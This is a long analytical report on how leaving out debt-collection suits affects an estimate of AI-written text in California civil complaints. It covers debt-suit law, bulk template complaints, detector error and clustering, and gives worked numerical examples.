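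Federal courts also mainly handle claims under federal law and larger disputes between people from different states, so most car accidents, evictions and small business disputes go to state court. In state courts nationwide, contract cases increased in 2022 and 2023 while tort and real estate cases did not, according to Law360. In the federal results above, by contrast, self-representation grew more in real property and torts than in contract. The federal results track the share of plaintiffs without lawyers, while the state figures count all new cases. Still, the different patterns are a good reason not to use a federal ranking to predict which Santa Clara complaints contain the most AI text.

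### Georgetown's objections

Georgetown Law argues that the simple and complex groups differ in plaintiffs' wealth as well as in paperwork. It puts the average salary of an American patent holder at $256,000 and notes that people with high incomes own most securities, so plaintiffs in complex cases can usually afford lawyers. Many people with civil rights, foreclosure or consumer disputes cannot. If economic hardship sends more people to court without lawyers, the increase would appear mainly in the simple group even if nobody used AI. Georgetown also notes that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before chatbots.

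The split between simple and complex cases can't distinguish between these explanations, because hardship and AI would both affect the same case types. Data on court fees offer a partial test. Federal courts can waive the filing fee for people who declare that they can't pay it. According to *The New Pro Se*, the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. If growing poverty had been the main cause of the increase, that share should have risen. However, the test misses people who earn too much to get a waiver but too little to afford a lawyer, and they may be the most likely to try a chatbot.

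The timing also gives each side some support. Georgetown Law dates the upward trend in federal filings to 2021, before ChatGPT, but filings by lawyers were rising then too. The self-represented share was 11.6% in fiscal year 2022 and 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. This fits the gradual spread of a new tool better than a recovery from the pandemic, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause, and Shah and Levy don't claim that it does.

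Another objection is that reduced federal enforcement could explain part of the increase in self-representation in 2025. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People who might once have relied on these agencies may have had to sue for themselves in consumer and civil rights cases, two of the areas where self-representation grew. But this can't explain the increase in fiscal year 2024, which ended before the new administration took office.

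Georgetown Law also distrusts Pangram's accuracy on legal text. Shah and Levy did run one test of it, on their 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. Pangram flagged only 1, so few of the 66 complaints it flagged in later years are likely to be false alarms. But with 86 possible case types, the 800 complaints average fewer than ten per type, so a high error rate in one small type could easily go unnoticed.

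The criticism wrongly describes the sample as 1,600 filings by self-represented litigants. The researchers also sampled complaints filed by lawyers, so the 18% result is not an estimate for people without lawyers. It is more comparable to the Santa Clara figure for all filers than to the 72% figure for self-represented filers, though the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Consumer credit suits are not debt collection

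In most federal "consumer credit" cases, the consumer sues the company. Growth in these cases is easy to mistake for growth in debt collection. Georgetown Law, for example, calls the category "consumer debt" and argues that people who fall behind on their debts get sued.

The federal cover sheet defines the category by two laws. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people sue credit bureaus, and sometimes lenders, over false information in their credit reports. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act lets them sue collectors who harass or deceive them. A lender can't use either law to recover an unpaid balance and has to sue the borrower another way, usually for breach of contract under state law.

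A lender's suit rarely qualifies for federal court. Because it does not depend on federal law, the two sides must come from different states and the amount in dispute must exceed $75,000. The typical consumer debt is much smaller. LexisNexis' *San Diego Superior Court Sees Major Surge in Collection Lawsuits* attributes the growth there to cases in which creditors or debt buyers seek less than $35,000.

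The federal government can sue in federal court to recover money owed to it, and defaulted student loans have their own case type. Shah and Levy count about 3,500 of these actual debt-collection suits before AI, compared with nearly 80,000 consumer credit cases.

Their data on who lacked a lawyer are also evidence against a wave of debtors in court. Cases in which only the plaintiff was self-represented nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in fiscal years 2015 to 2022 to 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant was self-represented, which would include borrowers sued by creditors, fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Hardship could still have played a part, because more unpaid debts also lead to more disputes with collectors and credit bureaus, and some of those disputes give consumers grounds to sue.

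Consumers can bring similar claims in California's superior courts. Such a suit may involve the same credit card and company as a debt-collection case, but it is not one, because the borrower is the plaintiff and wants compensation for how the company treated her. A researcher who identified collection cases by searching complaints for words such as "debt" and "collector" could remove it by mistake, losing the kind of complaint that a person without a lawyer might well draft with a chatbot.

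Lawyers who defend companies have described similar suits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *AI Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026) lists claims that self-represented people may prepare with AI, including state consumer protection claims, billing disputes with telecommunications providers, and complaints about marketing emails, recorded calls or website tracking. Mortgage servicers, which handle borrowers' monthly payments, face such suits too. Lee's *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (2026) reports that attorneys have found fabricated citations and debunked arguments throughout a wave of self-represented suits.

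These accounts show some of the disputes in which people use AI, but they aren't enough to rank case types by AI use. The lawyers work for the companies being sued, and they are most likely to notice AI when a complaint contains obvious mistakes. They probably wouldn't notice if a skilled employment lawyer used a chatbot to draft a sound complaint.

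## What is a debt-collection lawsuit, and how is one written?

Debt-collection suits make up a large part of California's civil caseload. KQED's "more than a third" figure excludes them. Law firms can produce the complaints in bulk by reusing the same text with different names, dates and amounts.

### From an unpaid account to a judgment

Suppose a woman in San Jose loses her job and stops paying her $6,000 credit card balance. After about six months without a payment, the bank charges off the debt, meaning it stops counting the balance as an asset, but she still owes the money. The bank can sue her itself or sell the account to a debt buyer, usually in a batch with many others and for a fraction of the balance. California law defines a debt buyer as a person or company that regularly buys charged-off consumer debt to collect it (Justia, *2019 California Code*, 2019). One debt buyer may resell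 the account to another, so she may never have heard of the company that sues her.

The debt buyer's lawyers file a complaint in the superior court, normally within four years of her last payment, and have someone deliver it to her, which is called service. She then has the usual 30 days to file an answer. Filing an answer costs $225, though people with low incomes can ask the court to waive the fee. The Debt Collection Lab, a research project that gathers court data on these suits, considers the fee a barrier for borrowers.

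An answer gives her more time to settle. Without one, the debt buyer can get a default judgment based only on its own papers, then take part of her wages, withdraw money from her bank account or place a claim on her property. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes a Michigan woman who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she had not known she owed.

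### Who sues, and who responds?

Banks and debt buyers both file these suits in large numbers. Debt Collection Lab's *California*, an online tracker with data from 21 counties, lists 589 plaintiffs and 295,206 suits since July 2022. Ten companies filed 58.5% of the suits. Four of the ten are debt buyers, led by Cavalry SPV with 23,912 suits, and six are banks, led by Discover with 21,366. Banks are more prominent in San Francisco. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America filed the most suits there, and three of the top ten plaintiffs are debt buyers, according to Debt Collection Lab's *San Francisco County*.

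Most defendants are individuals without lawyers. In the tracker's California data, 98.3% of defendants have no lawyer, and in San Francisco the share is 98.2%. The plaintiffs have lawyers, which is why even very small debts usually end up in regular civil court rather than small claims (Johnson Raba, 2023, *One-Sided Litigation*).

Most borrowers never respond. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Study of Debt Collection Lawsuits in California Shows Reforms’ Impact* (2023) found that 8.8% of defendants filed an answer in California cases brought from 2009 through 2020. A smaller Debt Collection Lab study, which included Santa Clara County, found a response rate of about 6%. Some borrowers may never have received the papers, and others may not know how to reply or may not recognize the company suing them.

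Creditors do not always get a judgment when a borrower fails to respond. Johnson Raba found that more than 90% of borrowers did not respond, but creditors obtained a judgment in only 57% of cases. In some of the remaining cases, the creditor probably failed to find the borrower, settled privately or dropped the claim. The tracker shows default judgments in 55.6% of suits in its California data, but in only 35.5% of those in San Francisco.

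### The court's definition of a collections case

California courts have a special category for many of these suits. Under Judicial Council of California's *Rule 3.740. Collections cases* (2026), a suit is a "collections case" if it meets all of these conditions:

- The plaintiff wants to recover a definite sum of money.
- The sum is no more than $35,000, not counting interest and attorney fees.
- The debt arose from a transaction in which someone acquired property, services or money on credit.
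- The plaintiff does not also seek tort or punitive damages, the return of land or other property, or an order seizing assets before judgment.

The plaintiff must tick the matching box on the civil case cover sheet. A bank's suit over a $6,000 card balance fits the definition, but a car lender's suit to get the car back does not. A bank's suit over a $50,000 loan doesn't fit either, although most people would call that debt collection too. The cover sheet has another collections box for such suits. The rule also covers business debts, so it would include a wholesaler's suit against a restaurant over $20,000 worth of food delivered on credit.

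The $35,000 limit replaced a $25,000 limit on January 1, 2026. The general ceiling for "limited civil" cases, the lower-value tier of civil suits, had already risen to $35,000 in 2024, and an advisory committee proposed the change to make the two limits match (Judicial Council of California, *Civil Practice and Procedure*, 2025). A $30,000 credit card suit therefore counts as a collections case under the rule if it was filed in January 2026, but not if it was filed a month earlier. Researchers who identify debt cases by this box alone would use a slightly wider category for 2026 than for earlier years.

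Courts manage collections cases on the assumption that most defendants won't respond. The plaintiff has 180 days from filing to serve every defendant and file proof of service, compared with 60 days in an ordinary civil case. The usual case management rules apply only if a defendant responds. If none does, the plaintiff must obtain a default judgment within 360 days of filing or explain to a judge why the court should not impose a fine.

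### What must a debt buyer's complaint contain?

California regulates debt buyers' complaints more closely than most. The Legislature passed the Fair Debt Buying Practices Act in 2013. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 233 (Leno and Correa)* (2013) describes the bill as regulating companies that buy charged-off consumer loans. One reason for the Act was "robo-signing", the practice of signing sworn statements about debts without personal knowledge of them. The Debt Collection Lab also points to the many borrowers who lost by default, so that nobody challenged these statements.

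Section 1788.58 of the Civil Code, which FindLaw reproduces in full, lists nine things that a debt buyer must state in its complaint:

1. It is a debt buyer.
2. What kind of debt this is and which consumer transaction it came from, in a short and plain statement.
3. It is the debt's sole owner or has authority to act for all the owners.
4. The balance at charge-off, with an explanation of any interest and fees added since.
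5. The date of default or of the last payment.
6. The name and address of the creditor that charged off the debt, and that creditor's account number.
7. The borrower's name and last known address in the creditor's records.
8. The name and address of every company that has bought the debt since charge-off.
9. It has complied with section 1788.52, which covers the records a debt buyer must have before it tries to collect.

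The debt buyer must also attach a copy of the contract or another document showing that the borrower agreed to the debt. Hospital debts require additional papers. The Act applies to debts sold since the start of 2014. It does not apply to a bank that sues over its own account, so a bank's complaint can be even shorter.

### How do law firms produce complaints in bulk?

The nine items are facts that a debt buyer already has in a database or needs to buy with the account. Each account can be a row in a spreadsheet, with columns for the borrower's name, address, balance and last payment. Ordinary document software can insert each row into a template to produce a complaint. A lawyer has to sign each complaint, but nobody needs to write new text for it.

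Some plaintiffs instead use the Judicial Council's form complaint for contract disputes. Because the form is not specific to debts, a debt buyer would need to add the required statements in an attachment. The alternative is a law firm's own template, which might look like this invented outline:

| Part of the complaint | Fixed text | Fields that change |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Law firm's details; "Complaint for money owed" | County, borrower's name |
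| Paragraph 1 | Plaintiff is a debt buyer and the sole owner of this debt. | None |
| Paragraph 2 | Defendant opened a credit card account and used it for purchases. | Bank's name and address, account number |
| Paragraph 3 | Defendant made the last payment on this date. | Date |
| Paragraph 4 | The bank charged off the account with this balance. | Balance, later interest and fees |
| Paragraph 5 | The bank's records give this as defendant's last address. | Address |
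| Paragraph 6 | These companies have bought the debt since charge-off. | Names and addresses |
| Paragraph 7 | Plaintiff has complied with section 1788.52. | None |
| Request | Plaintiff asks for this sum and the costs of the suit. | Amount |

If the firm is suing over a batch of accounts that its client bought from one bank, the bank and the chain of buyers may also be the same in every complaint, so only the borrower's details, the dates and the sums would change.

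Real complaints show signs of this method. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) quotes a sentence from one complaint that begins "The date of last payment on the credit account was on" and ends with the date. The awkward "was on" suggests that software or a clerk inserted a date into a ready-made sentence. San Diego court rulings on the legal research site Trellis also cite the same paragraphs, 4 and 5, of Midland Funding's complaints against two different people for the statement that the company is a debt buyer. Another ruling on Trellis cites the same paragraph numbers in a complaint by Cavalry, a different company. These rulings are weaker evidence than the complaints themselves would be, because the rulings also share wording and a judge may have copied some of the text from one to the next.

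### Errors in the judgments

A lawsuit written from an accurate template can still contain a wrong date or balance, and a borrower who doesn't respond won't correct the error. Worledge and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, checked how often this happens in 188 Los Angeles suits that debt buyers filed in 2023 and 2024 and won by default. Three trained law students independently compared each file, about 55 pages on average, with seven legal requirements, and the researchers used the majority view.

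| Problem found | Share of the 188 cases |
|---|---|
| Major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a suit filed too late | 4% |
| Mismatch that should have reduced the amount | 10% |
| Error that the debt buyer should have corrected before judgment | 32% |

Part of the sample came from all requests for default judgment, whether or not the court had granted them. The court had also granted every sampled request in this part, although six had major defects. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, while the students needed 14 minutes.

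Most of the errors were in the parts of a complaint that change from case to case. For a later experiment, the researchers drew 204 case reviews from the sample, with some cases appearing more than once. Problems with the last payment date or the filing deadline came up 32 times, problems with the borrower's address 19 times, and problems with the charge-off balance 14 times. No case lacked the required contract document or sworn statement.

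The Los Angeles court sends up to 30,000 default requests a year for manual review, and Worledge and colleagues estimate that more than a thousand judgments a year may be wrong. The estimate is rough because the 4% rate represents only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%. The audit also covered only debt buyers, while banks file many of the county's debt suits. A bank suing over its own account doesn't have to prove a chain of buyers and may have better records.

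Other evidence suggests that courts check these cases too lightly. California, Connecticut and Minnesota all require documents from the plaintiff, but Pew Charitable Trusts cites research from those states and warns that their courts may still be granting judgments in cases without merit. To speed up the checks, the Stanford team built an AI tool that finds the relevant passages in a case file. Law students who used it were 6% more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster than those without it.

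### How many of these suits are there?

The broadest California figures come from Johnson Raba, who studied 2.2 million debt suits in 16 counties with about 80% of the state's population. Debt suits made up an average of 25% of civil cases from 2009 to 2020, and 37% in 2019. The share may now be higher in some places. For 2025, LexisNexis counted more than 32,000 collections suits and 18,784 other civil suits in San Diego, so about 63% were for collections.

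Statewide totals fit this trend but can't confirm it. The Judicial Council of California's *Trial Court Operational Metrics* (2026) shows that limited civil filings rose about 35%, from 394,489 in fiscal year 2023–24 to 531,203 in 2024–25. This tier includes most collections cases, but also other small contract and injury suits. The council's *2026 Court Statistics Report* (2026) gives a higher total for 2024–25, 660,097, probably because it includes evictions. Its tables list evictions and small claims separately, but not collections.

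The Debt Collection Lab's tracker counts debt suits in the two counties in the Stanford figure, but doesn't give their share of the civil caseload. It lists 10,292 suits in Santa Clara County and 4,428 in San Francisco since July 2022. It gives two different end dates, November 2023 and March 2025, so the counts exclude 2026 either way. The San Diego data fit the earlier date better. The tracker lists 26,387 suits there, while the LexisNexis figures imply about 19,000 in 2023 alone, so a complete count through March 2025 should be much higher. If November 2023 is right, creditors filed about 7,300 suits a year in Santa Clara and 3,100 in San Francisco. If the count runs to March 2025, the averages fall to about 3,700 and 1,600.

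Creditors filed up to 4.7 million debt suits nationally in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025). Filings rose sharply in the next two years and again in 2025. Pew reports that St. Louis County, Missouri, had almost twice as many debt suits in 2025 as in 2019, and that Alabama's filings reached their highest level on record. In four states with data on plaintiffs, the debt buyer LVNV Funding filed 23% of the 2025 suits, nearly five times as many suits as it filed in 2019. The National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* reports that small claims filings also grew, from about 671,000 in 2021 to nearly 1 million in 2025, apparently because of disputes over debts and other small sums.

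Pew links the rise to inflation and record household debt, but suing has also become cheaper. David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who worked on the Los Angeles audit, told The New York Times (*It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court*, 2026) that technology helps debt buyers analyze large batches of accounts and profit from smaller balances. The newspaper also reports that the National Center for State Courts has said AI filing systems may explain part of the increase. According to LexisNexis, many large lenders and debt buyers advertise that they use automation and AI to monitor accounts, manage collections and predict risk. Those uses can increase the number of suits even if no language model writes the complaints.

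## Why were debt-collection cases set apart?

KQED gives the Stanford figure for lawsuits "other than debt collection cases" and Focal News gives it for "non-debt" lawsuits, but neither explains the exclusion. Stanford HAI names boilerplate as one reason detectors work less well on legal writing, but it makes that point about legal writing in general. The reasons below are therefore only possibilities, inferred from how collectors file suits and how detectors work. The researchers may have had any of them in mind, or a more practical reason, such as the cost of obtaining and scoring thousands of nearly identical documents.

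### How the researchers may have applied the exclusion

The news accounts also do not describe how the researchers identified the debt cases. The quickest way would be to exclude every suit with either of the two collections boxes ticked on its civil cover sheet. That would remove most suits by banks and debt buyers, along with some disputes between businesses.

A list of known collectors would be less complete. A list of the ten busiest collectors, for example, would miss about two in five of the California suits in the Debt Collection Lab's tracker. A keyword search would catch more, but it could wrongly remove consumers' suits against collectors.

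When the researchers removed the debt suits also matters. They could have left them out from the start, or collected and scored them and dropped them only when calculating the headline figure. In the second case, debt complaints from before ChatGPT might still have influenced the baseline for human writing. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 25% of human-written debt complaints and 5% of other human-written complaints, and debt suits make up 30% of the baseline. The average false-positive rate is then 11%. If the detector flags 40% of the non-debt complaints from 2026 and catches 95% of AI-assisted ones, the standard correction for detector errors gives an estimate of about 35% with the 11% rate, but 39% with the correct 5% rate.

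KQED mentions the exclusion when it reports the combined figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco. The study covers four courts, and the exclusion may not apply to the other two. The news reports also give no separate result for debt cases, so they don't show whether the researchers scored those cases at all.

### Can a detector read a template?

In a debt complaint made from a template, a detector mostly scores the fixed sentences, which someone may have written years before ChatGPT. The detector could mistake human boilerplate for AI writing or miss a template that a chatbot wrote.

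An estimate for all civil suits together would be distorted if the detector wrongly flagged debt complaints more or less often than the researcher assumed. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 complaints are debt suits written without AI and 700 are other suits, 270 of them written with AI help. The true share is 27%. A researcher corrects the detector's results by assuming that it catches 95% of AI-assisted complaints and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which is correct for the 700 other suits. The corrected estimate is about 34% if the detector wrongly flags 25% of the debt complaints, and about 25% if it flags none of them.

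Researchers could largely fix this by measuring the false-positive rate on old debt complaints, since the courts hold many thousands of them. But a single average rate for all civil suits would become wrong if the mix of cases changed. In this example, the average for human-written complaints is 11% when debt suits are 30% of them and 15% when they are half. Debt filings have been rising quickly in much of the country, and a researcher who kept using 11% would mistake part of such an increase for a rise in AI use.

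The detection rate is harder to measure, because a debt complaint of a few short factual statements looks even less like PhantomDocket's AI filings than other complaints do. To learn how often a detector catches AI-written debt complaints, researchers would need known examples. They could ask a chatbot to write complaints from the statements that California requires of debt buyers, but a real firm might have a chatbot revise two paragraphs of an old template. Georgetown Law notes that detectors are less accurate on such mixed text.

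This is a good reason to distrust a detector's results on debt suits and to keep them separate from the other results. It applies less well to suits by individuals who are owed money. A man who sells his car on credit and sues the buyer for the unpaid $14,000 may have to tick the collections box, but he has no template and may well ask a chatbot for a draft.

### One template, hundreds of complaints

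Suppose the 300 debt complaints in the example all come from one law firm and share one template. If a person wrote the template, 270 of the 1,000 complaints had AI help, or 27%. If a chatbot wrote it, 570 did, or 57%. The firm's choice changes the result by 30 percentage points, even though the other 700 complaints are the same in both cases.

A detector's mistake about a template would also be repeated across the complaints copied from it. Errors on unrelated complaints tend to average out, so a detector with a 5% false-positive rate will wrongly flag about 15 of 300 human-written texts. But it will give 300 near-copies almost the same score and flag nearly all of them or nearly none. A slight change in the threshold could then flag or clear the whole block. This might help explain how one detector could flag between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, but only if many of them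 were template complaints. Stanford HAI attributes the range simply to the detector's settings.

Statisticians call such complaints clustered, meaning that they are not independent observations. In the extreme case, where every complaint from a template has the same AI status, the number of independent complaints that would give equally precise information is:

effective sample size = *N*² / (*m*₁² + *m*₂² + …)

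Here *N* is the total number of complaints and each *m* is the number that share a template, with *m* = 1 for a unique complaint. For 300 complaints that share one template and 700 unique ones, the result is 1,000,000 / (90,000 + 700), or about 11. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a sample's result from the true value, is then about 15 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 complaints as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 points.

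Debt suits are concentrated among few enough plaintiffs for this to matter. If each of the 589 plaintiffs in the California tracker used a single template, the 295,206 suits would provide only as much information about drafting decisions as about 29 independent suits. The effective number of independent suits could be higher if one bank hired several law firms with different templates, or lower if one firm used the same template for several clients.

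Clustering is a problem when researchers work from a sample, when the detector may have misjudged a shared template, or when readers take the percentage to show how many people have started using AI. But if researchers examine every complaint filed in a county and a chatbot wrote the template behind 300 of them, all 300 contain AI text and the higher percentage is correct.

### Is reusing a template the same as drafting?

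Debt-collection suits filled in from a template add almost nothing to a study of how quickly people who draft complaints are taking up AI. A paralegal who loads 200 accounts into a template from 2019 makes no decision about whether to write with AI, whereas a tenant who sues her landlord over mold has to decide how to produce the text. Counting the 200 debt suits as 200 choices to write without AI would be misleading. If the firm had asked a chatbot to modernize the template once, in 2024, counting them as 200 choices to use AI would be just as misleading.

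Lawyers also reuse text in other kinds of cases. An employment lawyer usually starts from an earlier complaint, keeps the paragraphs on the law and rewrites the facts. A firm that brings many similar suits over defective cars may change little more than the model, the dates and the repairs. Drafting ranges from filling in blanks to writing every sentence, and debt suits are only the largest group near the fill-in-the-blank end. If the researchers were concerned about reuse, excluding near-copies in every case type would have addressed it better than excluding debt collection.

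The distinction also matters less to a court than to a researcher studying writing habits, because a clerk has to process each of the 200 suits and a defendant has to answer each one, whether or not anyone wrote it individually.

### The case for keeping debt suits in

Stanford HAI introduces the study with the concern that a wave of AI-generated cases could overwhelm the courts. Excluding debt collection leaves one of the largest groups of civil suits out of that assessment. These suits made up 37% of civil cases in 16 California counties in 2019. David Slayton, who heads administration at the Los Angeles County Superior Court, told Law360 that filings there had jumped over several years and that judges were each handling nearly 900 cases a year. An unanswered debt suit takes much less of a court's time than a contested injury case, but many such suits together still add to the workload.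 American courts review millions of default judgments a year, according to Worledge and colleagues.

Debt collectors may be using AI too. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that generative AI could be helping people without lawyers or "frequent filers like debt collection agencies", both common in contract cases, to write complaints. She had seen contract cases rising while tort and real estate cases were not, and she saw nothing in the economy to explain it.

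Robinson offered a possible explanation well before the Stanford study appeared, and she had no measurements of AI use by collectors. The timing fits only partly, because contract disputes were already driving the growth in filings in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only for the last month. A large collector also has little to gain from a chatbot, because it can already produce complaints from a template at almost no cost. A small firm taking on its first collection client has more reason to use one, as does a debt buyer that needs new templates for several states. Without a separate estimate for debt suits, Robinson's suggestion that AI might be at work in them remains untested.

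There is some reason to expect AI use in formulaic documents generally, because *Pro Se Automation* found that self-representation in federal courts grew most in case types with simple, formulaic paperwork. But the plaintiffs in those cases are mostly individuals writing such a document for the first time, and a chatbot saves them far more work than it saves a collection firm. The federal study also offers little guidance on how to handle debt suits. Lenders file so few of them in federal court that the study's researchers could sample complaints of every type without one template dominating the result.

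AI drafting could also matter more in a debt suit than in a contested one, because few borrowers respond and no opposing lawyer will point out an allegation that a chatbot invented. In the Los Angeles audit, though, most errors concerned dates, addresses and balances, which come from account records, not from drafting. Some courts have begun using AI to catch such errors. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that in preliminary evaluations of the Los Angeles court's work with Stanford, reviewers with AI support made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time than reviewers without it.

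Another drawback of any exclusion is that readers lose track of it. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reported that one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text. In the federal research it was covering, a detector had flagged 18% of 200 complaints from an archive that covers only part of the federal docket. Readers of the Stanford result could just as easily forget the words "other than debt collection cases."

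### Do the same reasons apply to evictions?

Evictions share most of the features that make debt suits awkward to measure. Landlords can use a court form with printed allegations, and some law firms file many evictions. If the researchers excluded debt suits because of boilerplate or repeated templates, they had similar grounds to exclude evictions, or at least those filed on the court form.

Neither KQED nor Focal News mentions an exclusion for evictions alongside the one for debt collection, so evictions appear to have been eligible for the study. Many may still be missing because California generally opens an eviction file to the public only if the landlord wins within 60 days of filing. The rule is meant to protect tenants from being turned down for housing because of a case they won or settled. Unless a court gave the researchers special access, the eviction complaints they collected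 would come mostly from cases that landlords won quickly.

Template text could also affect the results for personal injury and contract suits, because the Judicial Council publishes form complaints for both. *The New Pro Se* found AI-style text about three times as often in complaints that federal plaintiffs wrote freely as in those on court forms. If the Stanford researchers removed only debt collectors' template text, differences between the remaining case types could partly reflect how many plaintiffs used forms.

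### Other ways to handle repeated complaints

The simplest alternative is to report separate results for debt suits and everything else. Readers could then use the figure that suited their question, as they can with the separate results for form and free-form complaints in *The New Pro Se*. The debt estimate would need its own calibration. If the researchers could not find known AI examples for that, they could publish the shares of debt complaints flagged before and after ChatGPT's release. A large change would be worth investigating even without a precise estimate of AI use.

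Counting each template once would deal with repetition in every case type. Software can find near-copies by breaking each complaint into overlapping runs of, for example, five words and comparing the runs. A 600-word complaint contains 596 runs. If two complaints of that length differ by ten single words in separate places, up to 50 runs in each differ and the other 546 match. Together they contain 646 distinct runs, so they share about 85%. A researcher might treat any pair above 80% as one template, then check some pairs by hand to see whether that cutoff groups complaints that people wrote separately.

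Researchers could also give each filer equal weight, so that a law firm with 300 complaints counts as much as a person with one. This measures how common AI use is among filers, which is closer to what people usually mean by adoption. The table applies these methods to the earlier example of 1,000 complaints. In that example, one debt firm files 300 complaints from a single template, 60 other law firms file ten different complaints each, and 100 self-represented plaintiffs file one each. A third of the other firms' complaints and 70% of the self-represented plaintiffs' complaints have AI help.

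| Method | AI share if a person wrote the debt template | AI share if a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Count every complaint | 27% | 57% |
| Leave out debt suits | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Count each template once | 38.5% | 38.7% |
| Give each filer equal weight | 55.9% | 56.5% |

Counting each template once gives almost the same result as leaving out debt suits, and it keeps the debt firm in the data. Weighting by filer is just as stable but gives a much higher percentage, because self-represented people file only a tenth of the complaints but make up 62% of the filers. It would therefore describe the court's caseload poorly. It also requires reliable law firm names, but firms can merge or change their names, and court records can spell the same name in several ways.

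Researchers can check whether a few filers account for a trend without changing the headline figure. *The New Pro Se* compared first-time and repeat filers in federal court and concluded that AI-style drafting was not just a habit of people who sue often. In Santa Clara, researchers could leave out one large law firm at a time and recalculate the attorney share. They could also keep every complaint and calculate the margin of error by resampling whole firms instead of single complaints, so that the margin would be suitably wide if the result depended on a few templates.

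## How does leaving them out change the "more than a third" figure?

Leaving out debt-collection cases raises the AI share if debt complaints contain less AI writing than other complaints, and lowers it if they contain more. The size of the change depends on how many debt suits there are.

### The share for all civil suits

The AI share of all civil complaints is a weighted average:

all-case share = (1 − *d*) × *p* + *d* × *q*

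Here *d* is debt suits' share of all civil complaints, *p* is the AI share among non-debt complaints, and *q* is the AI share among debt complaints. The published headline gives *p* only as "more than a third", so the 35% used below is illustrative, as are the values of *d* and *q*.

Suppose a county receives 1,000 complaints, of which 300 are debt suits. Of the other 700, 35%, or 245, have AI help. The share of all complaints with AI help is then 24.5% if none of the debt complaints have it, 27.5% if 10% of them do, and 54.5% if all of them do. Without any information about AI help in debt complaints, the share could be anywhere between the lowest and highest of these figures.

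The share of debt complaints written with AI help, *q*, could be above zero, because a collection firm may have used a chatbot to write or revise its template. In this example, at least 89 of the 300 debt complaints, or about 30%, would need AI help for the share across all cases to exceed a third.

Rearranging the formula gives the effect of the exclusion directly:

*p* − all-case share = *d* × (*p* − *q*)

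Leaving out debt complaints doesn't change the figure if they have the same AI share as the rest, however numerous they are. If debt complaints make up 30% of all complaints (*d*), each 10-point change in their AI share (*q*) moves the all-case share by only 3 points, so even a rough estimate of *q* would help a lot. For example, if researchers could establish only that *q* is between 0% and 20%, the all-case share would be between 24.5% and 30.5%.

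The table keeps *p* at 35% and varies the debt share.

| Debt share of complaints (*d*) | All-case share if *q* = 0% | All-case share if *q* = 10% | All-case share if *q* = 100% | *q* needed for an all-case share of one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 41.5% | 18.3% |
| 20% | 28.0% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 26.7% |
| 25% | 26.3% | 28.8% | 51.3% | 28.3% |
| 30% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 54.5% | 29.4% |
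| 37% | 22.1% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 30.5% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 67.5% | 31.7% |
| 63% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 76.0% | 32.4% |

The debt-suit shares of 25% and 37% come from the 16-county study and the 63% from San Diego, so none is for Santa Clara or San Francisco in 2026. If debt complaints contain no AI text, the share of all complaints with AI text stays above a third only if debt suits make up less than about 5% of complaints, which is far below all three figures.

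The last column depends heavily on the exact value of *p*, because 35% is barely more than a third. If *p* were 38%, which also fits the headline, and debt suits were 30% of complaints, *q* would need to be only about 22%.

AI writing that the detector missed could offset much of the effect of leaving out debt suits. Stanford HAI calls the study's estimates conservative. If the true share of non-debt complaints with AI writing were 45%, the share across all cases would be 31.5% even with no AI in the debt complaints.

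### Other cases missing from the count

Evictions may be another large group missing from the figure, because California keeps many eviction files closed to the public and the researchers may have had few eviction complaints to examine. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 complaints, made up of 300 debt suits, 200 evictions and 500 other suits, 175 of the other suits are AI-assisted if the 35% describes only that group. If no debt complaints are AI-assisted, the share across all cases is again 24.5% when evictions have the same AI share as the other suits, and 17.5% when no evictions are AI-assisted.

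With real data, *d* also has to come from the right set of cases. In this example, debt suits are 30% of all complaints but 37.5% of the 800 left after excluding evictions. Published debt shares also differ because one court's "civil cases" may include evictions or small claims that another counts separately.

### How a change in the mix affects the trend

The all-case share can fall even if nobody changes how they write. If *p* is 35% and *q* is 0%, a rise in the debt share from 30% to 40% lowers the all-case share from 24.5% to 21%. In the county with 1,000 complaints, this would happen if collectors filed 467 suits instead of 300 while everyone else still filed 700. There would still be 245 AI-assisted complaints, but the total would rise to 1,167.

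Growth on that scale is realistic, since debt suits in St. Louis County nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025. It could also hide a real increase in AI use. In this example, the AI share among non-debt complaints would have to rise from 35% to almost 41% to keep the all-case share at 24.5%. This is a strong argument for tracking non-debt suits separately to see whether drafting habits are changing.

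Leaving out debt suits may make the increase look larger, but it can't account for all of it. Stanford HAI found almost no signs of AI in the Santa Clara complaints it examined from 2022. If 35% of non-debt complaints contained AI text in 2026, then at least 13% of all complaints did, even assuming that debt suits were as common as in San Diego and none contained AI text.

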